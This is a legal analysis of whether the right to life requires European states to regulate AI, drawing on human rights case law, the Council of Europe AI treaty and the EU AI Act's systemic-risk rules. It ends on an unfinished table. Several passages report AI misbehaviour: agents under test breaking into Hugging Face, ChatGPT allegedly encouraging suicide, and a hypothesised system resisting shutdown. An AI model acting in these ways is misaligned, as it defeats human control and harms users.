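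Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. The complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. In Europe, this would be an obvious occasion to invoke the right to life, but the complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September the state also requested an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision, and Bot Mutiny reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. A European government bringing such a case could say it was fulfilling its positive obligation, but it would still need a consumer or safety law to sue under.

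### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened a separate treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025 the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and about a dozen others had signed it. None had ratified it by then, though some may have done so since.

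Once the treaty is in force, the parties must provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. They must ensure that people can complain to a competent authority, and that people significantly affected by a system can get enough information to contest its use. The Council of Europe handbook also describes a provision that requires the parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights throughout a system's life cycle. These duties resemble the framework duty under the right to life, but the treaty explicitly applies them to AI.

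Individuals cannot enforce the treaty internationally because there is no court or committee to which they could apply. A conference of the parties, made up of governments, will oversee it. Each party may choose either to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies that do not act on behalf of public authorities or to take other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence.

The European Court of Human Rights often interprets the Convention in the light of other treaties, so a bereaved family bringing a case under the Convention could still cite the AI treaty as evidence of what European states now regard as adequate protection. The state's duty to protect life would still come from the right to life.

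## How certain a danger must be before the right to life applies

The cases closest to AI arose from events that had already happened, such as a shooting, an explosion or a mudslide. The gravest danger that researchers attribute to AI is human extinction, which no court could remedy afterwards. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to prevent extinction. It combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, which allows authorities, or on stronger readings requires them, to act against a serious danger before it is scientifically certain.

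### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Their argument has six steps:

1. Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Others disagree and nobody knows the probability, but it is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
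3. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, and human rights bodies increasingly interpret that obligation in a precautionary way.
6. States must therefore regulate AI against the possibility of extinction, even while scientists disagree about whether the possibility is real.

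Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this danger exists at all, which makes it harder to regulate than a danger known to exist but of unclear likelihood. But they argue that waiting for proof could be fatal. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled than it is now and Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

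The best authority for step 4 is a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber advised that states sponsoring mining companies must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that ignoring such indications would breach their duty of due diligence. AI would easily meet that test. But Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, on which precaution only protects a state that has chosen to act. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, lets a government rely on a respected minority of scientists when it restricts a product to protect health. On the weaker reading, the EU could defend a strict AI law against a developer's challenge, but citizens could not demand that it pass one.

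Critics such as McGinnis, and Castro and McLaughlin, object that precaution sacrifices assured benefits to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply with a passage from Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* (2005) is a standard attack on the precautionary principle. Sunstein makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability, where he favours a large margin of safety and asks only that regulators achieve it as cheaply as they can.

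On what the regulation should contain, Druzin and colleagues repeat the list from *Budayeva*, which runs from licensing to supervision, and leave the details to others. They suggest that developers should have to prove a product safe before selling it, which would reverse the usual burden of proof, but concede that this version of precaution lacks international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

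### The step from the environment to AI

The weakest step is the third, which extends precaution from environmental law to AI. Druzin and colleagues cite much of the evidence against it in their footnotes. In a 1998 ruling on hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body found that outside environmental law the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel said it knew of no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar who thinks precaution obliges states to act, concluded in 2007 that general international law limits the principle to the environment.

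On the other side, Druzin and colleagues can cite leading textbooks, the WTO's agreement on food safety, and treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. In those treaties, however, states agreed in writing to precaution for one kind of product at a time, and they have not done so for AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty comes closest, since it requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights.

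Step 5 has the same problem. The UN Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life in its 2019 general comment, but in a paragraph on climate change and environmental damage. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in a 2017 opinion on the environment. The Strasbourg judgments that Druzin and colleagues describe as precautionary in substance include *Öneryıldız*, which concerned a methane explosion, and a case about flooding from a reservoir above a Russian city. Nobody disputed that these hazards could kill.

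There is still a good case for extending the principle. The reasons for precaution are that some damage is irreversible, proof may come too late, and whoever creates the danger often has most of the information about it. These reasons apply to AI at least as well as to chemicals. But they are reasons for a court to develop the law, and Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on the law already including this extension.

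EU law makes it easier to apply the right to life to a danger that is still uncertain. The EU treaties mention precaution only in connection with the environment, but in *Artegodan* (2002) the EU's General Court held that it is a general principle that also protects health and consumer safety. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice wrote that the legislature had to act once it knew of "serious scientific information" about potential risks from a fairly new product.

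That sounds like the duty Druzin and colleagues want, but no EU court appears to have used the precautionary principle to make an unwilling legislature act. In *Pillbox 38*, a manufacturer challenged rules that the EU had already made, and the Court relied on precaution to uphold them. In *Artegodan*, the General Court annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because no new evidence about them had emerged.

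In *Pfizer* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved that the feed caused resistant infections in people. It held that authorities need not wait for proof but may not act on a purely hypothetical risk that rests on conjecture. EU lawmakers may therefore regulate AI as a precaution when the evidence of danger goes beyond conjecture, even if it falls short of proof. To show that they must regulate, a claimant has to rely on the right to life, and the degree of certainty required varies a good deal across the cases on that right.

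### Reactors and a particle collider

The applicants in *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) were ten people who lived within five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station near Bern. Its operator wanted an indefinite extension of its licence and permission to produce 10 per cent more power. The residents submitted expert opinions that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects and that an accident was more likely than usual. The Swiss government rejected their objections and extended the licence for ten years. No court could review that decision, so the residents complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

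The Court ruled against them by twelve votes to eight because they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was serious, specific and, most importantly, imminent. It therefore considered both the danger and the benefit of any extra safety measures hypothetical.

Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the dissenters, asked whether local people would "first have to be irradiated" before they could go to court. He pointed out that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to those living closest to the plant, so they evidently thought an accident possible. He also wanted the Court to strengthen the precautionary principle.

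Neighbours of another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, relied on a more detailed report in *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). The report, by a German research institute called the Institute for Applied Ecology, found that the plant's safety systems were seriously flawed by comparison with newer reactors. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did, split fifteen to fifteen. The Court thought the report still did not show an imminent danger to the applicants. The Swiss government had relied on two safety bodies independent of the operator, and international inspectors had later found the plant in very satisfactory condition, although they recommended improvements.

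The Court also noted that many of the applicants' arguments applied to every nuclear plant. It held that how best to regulate nuclear power is a policy decision for each state to take "according to its democratic processes". Swiss voters had rejected a proposal to abandon nuclear power in 1990 but approved a moratorium on new plants. A complaint that all advanced AI is too dangerous would probably get the same answer.

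In both cases, the applicants claimed a right to a court hearing under Article 6 of the Convention, which applies only if the result of the proceedings would directly decide a person's rights. Neither judgment decided what the right to life requires. Druzin and colleagues cite *Balmer-Schafroth* as an example of a restrictive approach to protecting life, but it is less of an obstacle to their argument than this description suggests, because a state might have to regulate a danger that is too remote to entitle each neighbour to a hearing.

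In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a case about a danger to everybody. A German woman living in Zurich feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would create tiny black holes that could grow and destroy the Earth. She relied on the right to life in the German constitution to argue that the German government, which helps to fund CERN, should intervene. She could cite a few scientists who shared her fear, but CERN had pointed out in its safety reports that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it.

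The Constitutional Court refused to take the case. Its 1978 Kalkar ruling on a nuclear reactor had set a strict standard for remote dangers, but the complainant still had to explain coherently how the harm could come about. She had to address the established physics that contradicted her theory and could not rely on a general distrust of science instead. However great the alleged damage, she had to show an at least conceivable connection between the experiments and the destruction of the Earth.

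That last point matters for AI because arguments about extinction depend so heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI kills all 450 million people in the EU. The expected loss is 45,000 lives a year, more than twice the number who die on EU roads. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is less than one life a year. A decade without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely under either figure, so a court could not learn from experience which was right. If a court accepted an unsupported figure because the stakes were high, anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a bad enough result.

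People who sue over the dangers of AI are in a better position than the woman in Zurich. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected her theory, whereas some leading AI researchers warn of extinction and can explain how it might happen. A developer might train a system to pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and the system might then prevent people from switching it off. Scientists dispute how likely this is, but a German court could hardly call it inconceivable. The claimants would still have to show that the government's existing precautions were clearly inadequate, because German courts leave the choice of protection largely to the legislature.

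### Cyanide, rising seas and toxic waste

The European Court of Human Rights required less certainty in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). A gold mine near the home of Vasile Tătar and his son Paul in Baia Mare used cyanide to extract metal from old mining waste. In January 2000 a dam failed and about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water ran into rivers. Paul had asthma, which his father blamed on the cyanide.

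The Court found no proof that cyanide had caused or worsened the asthma, but it still ruled against Romania because the authorities had not properly assessed the mine's risks or informed the people who lived near it, and had let it keep operating after the accident. Druzin and colleagues rely on the judgment because the Court cited the precautionary principle to support its ruling. But the dam had already burst by the time of the ruling, and the violation was of Article 8, the right to private and family life, although the father had originally invoked the right to life.

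*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) involved a danger further in the future. Eight people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait told the UN Human Rights Committee that the rising sea would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Floods had already damaged houses, crops and family graves. Druzin and colleagues correctly cite the decision as evidence that a threat to life need not be imminent, but they do not mention that the islanders lost their right-to-life claim.

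The majority of the Committee reasoned that 10 to 15 years gave Australia time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them, and that Australia was already building sea walls. The Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture, because the damage to these had already begun. The right to life therefore still applied although the danger was years away, but Australia had longer to comply. A government that accepted forecasts putting dangerous AI only two or three years away could hardly claim the same extra time.

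The best authority for claimants in AI cases is probably *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste across an area near Naples where almost three million people live. Parliamentary inquiries and health studies documented the dumping and the high rates of cancer there. Italy argued that the applicants had not proved that the pollution had made any one of them ill.

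The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the right to life. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which it considered imminent because people had been living with the pollution for years. The Court took a precautionary approach. Because the authorities had long known of the general danger, uncertainty about its exact effects on each resident did not relieve them of their duty. The Court gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive plan, with independent monitoring and a public source of information.

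The decisions are easier to reconcile if one looks at what exactly was uncertain.

| Case | Well established | Uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balmer-Schafroth* and *Athanassoglou* | Reactor accidents can kill | Whether an accident at these plants was likely | No right to a court hearing |
| CERN collider | The experiments would take place | Whether they could cause the harm at all | Complaint rejected |
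| *Tătar* | The mine used a poison, and its dam had failed | Whether the poison had made the son ill | Violation of Article 8 |
| *Daniel Billy* | The sea was rising | Whether Australia would act in time | No violation of the right to life, but violations of two other rights |
| *Cannavacciuolo* | Toxic waste covered a large area, and the state knew | Whether it had made any particular resident ill | Violation of the right to life |

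Courts tolerate uncertainty about who will be hurt much more readily than uncertainty about whether the danger exists. Some AI dangers resemble the waste near Naples. If a chatbot is known to encourage suicide in a small fraction of vulnerable users, a state cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody can identify those users. The risk of extinction falls somewhere between the reactors and the collider. Opponents of a claim based on that risk would compare it to the collider, while supporters would compare it to a reactor without an independent safety inspectorate.

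### Climate change and the people who count as victims

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) is the Strasbourg judgment closest to a claim about a danger that everybody shares. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, and four of its members individually, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Their evidence was strong, because the UN's climate panel had shown that heatwaves kill older women in particular, and governments had accepted its findings.

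The association won its case under Article 8, not under the right to life. The Court held that the right to life could apply to climate change where there is a real and imminent risk to life. It doubted whether Switzerland's failings had serious enough consequences to meet that test, but saw no need to decide. Article 8 also protects health and quality of life, which can suffer long before a person's life is in danger, and the state's duties under it are largely the same as under the right to life. Switzerland had breached those duties by failing to set a national limit on its remaining emissions and by missing its earlier targets.

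The four women lost, although all had suffered in the heat. To count as a victim of climate change, an individual must face particularly intense exposure to its effects and have a pressing need for protection that nothing else meets. The Court set this high threshold because otherwise almost anyone could sue over general policy. To offset this, it allowed associations to bring such claims if they are lawfully established, exist to defend people against climate change and represent those affected, even if none of their members qualifies as a victim.

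A claim about human extinction would be weak under these rules because everyone would die, so nobody is more exposed than anyone else. An AI safety organisation could ask for the same treatment as the Swiss association, but the Court justified that exception by the special features of climate change, including its effects on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to extend the exception to associations complaining about toxic waste. The Court would have to create a new exception for AI, though the organisation could at least make the argument about future generations.

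Article 8 might still be the more promising basis for claims about AI that harms people without killing them. It covers mental as well as physical integrity, so it could apply to a companion chatbot that makes its users dependent. It does not lower the threshold for dangers that threaten everybody, because the test for who counts as a victim is the same as under the right to life.

### What would make an AI danger foreseeable

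Together, these rulings suggest that a claimant would have to describe a coherent way AI could kill people, support it with respectable science, and show that the authorities knew of the danger and failed to take a useful step they could have taken. The events of 2026 made most of these points easier to show.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess AI. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explained that researchers had long expected loss of control to need three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

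A court therefore has documented evidence for part of the mechanism, but the step from a break-in to mass death is still a forecast. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Courts may come to rely on its findings, especially if governments endorse them, as the European Court of Human Rights relied on the climate panel's reports in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

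The panel concluded that the immediate lesson of the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. This is its most useful finding for a claimant because, unlike most warnings about frontier AI, it points to a specific remedy. A state can require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, and a court can ask why it has not done so. Such a rule would be a small burden compared with a halt to AI development, so a government could not easily call it disproportionate.

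In July the same panel had warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is weak evidence of danger, since science cannot give that guarantee for many other technologies either. But Bengio's statement does make it harder for a government to defend inaction by saying it was waiting for proof.

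Several developers have also supplied evidence by publishing ratings of their own models, such as how well they can carry out cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In 2026 some models reached the upper levels of these scales, while developers rated other risks, such as a model acting unsafely on its own initiative, as low. A high rating is good evidence that a danger was foreseeable, because the developer knows the model best and has commercial reasons to play the danger down. But the rating usually describes what a model could do, and the chance that someone will die also depends on the safeguards and on who has access. A low rating would help the government's defence, unless the claimant could show that nobody independent had checked it.

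Incident disclosures are usually better evidence than ratings because they describe what a system did. But the more a company discloses, the more its regulator knows, and the easier it becomes to hold both responsible for a later death. This gives both a reason to prefer less disclosure. A state that relied on voluntary disclosure would learn most from the most candid developers, who may not be the most dangerous.

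Two groups that advise the Commission have also warned EU institutions about AI. In a joint statement published on 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics wrote that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They accepted that lower-risk uses of AI could advance faster, but wanted stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it.

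A claimant could use the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement to show that the Commission knew about the danger. The Commission could answer that the same advisers considered current EU law ambitious and called for it to be implemented and enforced effectively. The statement therefore better supports a complaint that the EU is enforcing the AI Act too weakly than a complaint that the Act is inadequate.

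On this evidence, a court could already treat some deadly uses of AI as foreseeable. The clearest example is an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers, since agents have broken into real systems and the danger to patients is obvious. The danger of AI helping someone develop a biological weapon is less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is coherent and has serious scientific support, but experts disagree too much for a court to order drastic measures. The court would more likely require a state to assess the danger and supervise developers.

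Claimants may not need to mention extinction. Isolating tests, reporting incidents and having outsiders evaluate models would help to prevent it, but smaller dangers, which are much easier to prove, also justify these measures. Only a very large danger could justify some other measures, such as a long pause in training, but courts would probably leave those to legislatures anyway.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

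EU lawmakers have already required precautions against uncertain dangers from AI, without deciding whether the right to life obliged them to. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale, for example through thousands of products that run on the same faulty model.

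The UN Human Rights Committee also uses "reasonably foreseeable" as its standard for threats to life. The Act does not require the danger to be imminent or anyone to prove that they are a victim. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly.

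These duties are precautionary. They apply because a model is very capable, even if there is no evidence that this particular model is dangerous. Druzin and colleagues write that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. The Act never mentions extinction, but recital 110 lists problems of control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers that follow the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code's recitals recognise the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data are too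 poor for a full assessment.

Under the Code, each developer decides which of these risks are acceptable. The developer first writes its own criteria, normally as tiers based on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a developer might put a model that repeats textbook knowledge in the lowest tier, one that helps a biology student to make a known pathogen in the next, and one that helps experts to design a new pathogen in the highest. It then decides which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards, tests the model, and allows a safety margin for mistakes in the tests. If the risk is not acceptable by those criteria, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may release the model and send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision.

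This partly resembles the reversed burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues favour, because the developer has to justify the release instead of the public having to prove the danger. But the developer also chooses the standard and does not need the AI Office's approval. The Code does require independent evaluators in many cases, and the office can demand changes or restrict a model after release.

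The Code also requires each signatory to assign four tasks within the company and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the tasks as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Clear responsibilities make a company less likely to overlook a danger, but the people who hold them still apply the company's own view of what risk is acceptable.

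Letting each company form that view is riskier for a shared catastrophe than for an infusion pump, because the companies' risks add up. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their models cause a disaster killing millions of people. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent a year and almost 10 per cent over ten years. Even if every developer keeps to its own limit, none is responsible for the total risk.

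A court would probably accept the Code's method, since states have wide discretion over how they protect life. The lack of a public limit on the total risk is harder to defend. The EU could not easily argue that the danger is mere conjecture, because its own legislation defines systemic risk by reasonably foreseeable effects.

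## What the right to life has changed in other dangerous industries

The Code of Practice lets each AI developer decide which risks are acceptable, and no court has yet reviewed such a decision. But courts have reviewed safety rules for reactors, steelworks, shipyards, diving companies and medical devices. In each of these industries, we can compare the technical rules with what judges added on the basis of fundamental rights, and see what happened afterwards.

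### Kalkar and the limits of practical reason

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a reactor only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the Act was valid.

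The German Constitutional Court, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the Act. It compared three ways in which a law can refer to technical knowledge:

- **Generally recognised technical rules.** Officials need only find out what most practitioners think. This is easy to apply but lags behind new developments.
- **The state of the art.** A precaution can be compulsory before most practitioners have accepted it, though officials then find it harder to establish the facts.
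- **The state of science and technology.** The operator must take whatever precautions the latest research shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

The Atomic Energy Act used the third and strictest wording. The Court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", because the required level of safety rises with scientific knowledge even if parliament never amends the Act. It thought fixed safety figures would make people less safe. Under its reading of the Act, the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the consequences would be worse. The Court also held that the legislature may have to reconsider its decision to allow a technology if unforeseen developments call that decision into question.

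The Court also reasoned that the state could approve hardly any technology if it had to rule out every danger to life with absolute certainty. Once the best available science makes an accident practically inconceivable, the remaining uncertainty lies beyond the threshold of "practical reason". This uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge, so it is inescapable and all citizens have to bear it.

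The same science determines both the precautions an operator must take and the threshold beyond which it need not address a risk. If new research shows that an accident once thought inconceivable could happen, the risk no longer lies beyond that threshold, and the operator must deal with it. The Court gave no probability for the threshold.

The ruling did not change the wording of the Act, and it left the difficult judgements to officials. In 1985, in a case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court cited *Kalkar* and held that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a claimants' brief against another nuclear plant, quotes a later decision that repeats the point. The Wyhl court did require officials to consider every defensible scientific view, including minority views. Builders finished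 the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never operated. The state government withheld permission, costs grew, and the project ended in 1991.

### Ilva and the health of a city

The most dramatic result came in the case of the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, in southern Italy. EU law on industrial emissions already required such a plant to have a permit, use the best available techniques and cause no significant pollution. But from 2012 Italy ran the plant under special legislation. Kokott (2023) describes this legislation in *Ilva and Others*, her opinion as Advocate General. After a judge ordered the plant's seizure that year, the government issued a decree that let production continue for 36 months because the plant was of strategic national importance.

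Later laws moved the deadline for environmental improvements from August 2016 to June 2017, then to September 2017, and then to August 2023. One law treated the whole improvement plan as complete if the operator had carried out 80 per cent of the measures due by July 2015. Health authorities had to report every year on illness around the plant, but even an alarming report did not by itself change the permit.

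Residents asked a Milan court to stop the pollution, and that court referred three questions to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *C.Z. and Others v Ilva SpA in Amministrazione Straordinaria* (2024), answered as follows:

1. Authorities must assess a plant's effects on human health, as well as on the environment, whenever they grant or reconsider its permit.
2. They must take into account every harmful substance the plant is liable to emit, including substances that nobody assessed for the first permit.
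3. A state may not keep extending the deadline for protective measures after serious and significant risks to health have come to light. The plant must suspend operation instead.

The Court cited the Charter only for its first answer, relying on Article 35, which calls for a high level of health protection in all EU policies, and Article 37, which does the same for the environment. It did not cite the right to life or the right to integrity. Articles 35 and 37 are weaker than those rights, since the official Explanations class Article 37 as a principle, which courts can use to interpret legislation but on which nobody can directly base a claim. The Court based its third answer, which eventually led to the furnaces' closure, on the emissions directive alone.

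The case then returned to Milan, where the Court of Appeal ordered the companies in July 2026 to suspend the "hot area", which contains the blast furnaces, within 90 days. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Former Ilva site, Milan Court of Appeal* reports the court's reasoning. Health studies had found significantly more deaths and hospital admissions near the plant than further away, although the air met the legal limits and the plant was producing at most about half of the 6 million tonnes a year its permit allowed. The judges concluded that meeting the limits was not enough to avert a serious risk to health. They also set aside part of the 2025 permit because it gave inadequate protection, according to SteelOrbis' *Milan Court of Appeal orders shutdown of hot area of former Ilva*.

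The company objected that the judges had taken over the permit authority's job by deciding what the permit had to contain, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The objection has some merit, since the court allowed the furnaces to restart only once all asbestos was removed and fine dust was within safe limits. But Italy's highest court rejected the appeals in October. Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026) predicts that the ruling will close the whole Taranto plant and endanger the group's northern factories, which depend on its steel. The group employs almost 10,000 people. By 3 November a contractor had begun switching off the furnaces, according to EUROMETAL's *Acciaierie d'Italia begins shutdown of blast furnaces at Italy's largest steel plant* (2026).

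The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Italy over the same plant in 2019, under the right to private life, but production continued. The later case had more effect because a national court could give orders directly to the operator, and because the directive required suspension where there was a serious danger. Fundamental rights helped to widen what officials must assess, but the suspension requirement came from a detailed safety law.

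### Asbestos in Malta

For decades, workers repairing ships at Malta's state-owned shipyard broke open asbestos insulation. The government repeatedly amended its 1953 dock safety regulations, but they never mentioned asbestos. New regulations in 1987 required official approval for toxic materials and periodic tests of workshop air, but the government could not show that anyone had approved the asbestos or tested the air. Malta did not pass laws with practical protections against asbestos until the early 2000s, when the workers were leaving.

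In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life in the complaint brought by the family of Mr Attard, a worker who had left the yard in 1974 and died in 2006 of a cancer linked to asbestos. For the workers who were still alive, the Court found a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life, although the state's failings were largely the same.

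The Court held that Malta's government knew or ought to have known of the danger of asbestos from the early 1970s at the latest. Malta had argued that the world recognised the danger only in the late 1970s, and that it had never ratified the 1986 international convention on asbestos. The Court instead considered the workers' list of hundreds of publications from 1930 onwards, many of them in British medical journals. Maltese doctors trained on the British model, and the Court found it inconceivable that the country's chief medical officers had no access to this research.

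The Court therefore required the state to protect the people at risk through effective rules or other practical measures, and to inform them. The yard had handed out flimsy disposable masks, which the government tried to present as an implicit warning. The Court did not set a limit for asbestos fibres in the air. It awarded €30,000 to Mr Attard's family and €9,000 to most of the others. One man whose tests showed no asbestos disease received €1,000, so exposure without adequate protection or information was enough for an award.

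The *Brincat* judgment changed little in Malta's legislation. The government's official report on carrying it out, *Communication from Malta concerning the case of Brincat and Others against Malta* (2015), lists the payments made and then cites laws and a safety agency that already existed. Those laws probably owed more to Malta's entry into the EU in 2004, which required it to adopt EU rules on asbestos at work. The judgment mainly affected later compensation claims. MaltaToday's *Legislation failed to protect workers from asbestos* reports that at least one Maltese judge has relied on *Brincat* in favour of an asbestos victim.

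### Secret decompression tables in Norway

A diver who returns to normal pressure too quickly can suffer decompression sickness, which may damage the brain and spine. Diving companies in the North Sea oil industry used decompression tables to decide how long the return should take. According to the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway*, a long decompression was expensive, and companies kept their tables secret from competitors.

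Norway had detailed safety regulations, and officials had to authorise diving operations, but for years they did not require companies to submit their decompression tables. One Norwegian court found that officials had left some tables unreviewed because they did not understand them. In 1984 the regulator compared most of the tables then in use and found the differences "disturbing". For a dive to 1,000 feet, the slowest table took almost a week longer than the fastest. The fastest was quicker than a schedule that other companies used only to abandon a dive in a serious emergency. The regulator raised its concern with a committee of diving doctors, but apparently not with the divers.

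In *Case of Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), seven disabled divers complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court rejected most of their case, including the general complaint under the right to life, because Norway had gone to some lengths to protect divers. It found a violation only of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the authorities had not made the companies disclose their decompression tables or told the divers how the tables differed and why this worried officials. The Court saw no need to decide whether the same failure had also violated the right to life, since the main problem was long-term illness rather than sudden death.

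At the time, experts disagreed about whether diving caused lasting harm. Norway relied on that uncertainty in its defence, but the Court treated it as a reason for "a very cautious approach". Two judges dissented. The Court judged the authorities by the knowledge of the period, so they had to share information that they already had or could easily have demanded. It did not decide how fast a diver can safely surface.

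The technical improvement again came before the judgment. Norway had introduced standard decompression tables in 1990, 23 years earlier, and decompression sickness then became extremely rare. It had also paid compensation under a 2004 scheme without accepting legal liability. After the judgment, it offered €8,000 to other divers and survivors who had received that compensation, according to the Norwegian government's *Redress for former divers and survivors*.

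### Breast implants and the companies that certify devices

The infusion pump is a medical device, and lawmakers changed the rules for medical devices after a scandal, with rights playing little part. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone, which was not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company acting as a notified body, had approved and monitored the manufacturer's quality system, but it announced all its visits in advance.

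Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012. The maker was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, they had to do whatever was necessary to meet their obligations. The Court accepted that their work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from them. It based its ruling on the medical devices directive, not on the Charter. Schmitt then lost in Germany because the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had had no reason for suspicion. In 2021 a Paris appeal court, applying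 French law, found the same company negligent.

Regulation 2017/745, which EU lawmakers adopted less than two months after *Schmitt*, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The Commission had already recommended such visits in 2013, so the ruling did not cause this requirement. Recital 89 lists the Charter rights that the regulation respects in particular: human dignity, the integrity of the person, data protection, freedom of art and science, the freedom to conduct a business, and property. The last two mainly protect companies. The right to life is missing, as it is from the similar list in the AI Act. The rules on informed consent in clinical investigations reflect the right to integrity, but the regulation justifies its checks on dangerous products on grounds of health and safety.

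### Duties instead of numbers

| Case | Right or rule behind the decision | What the court required | What changed afterwards |
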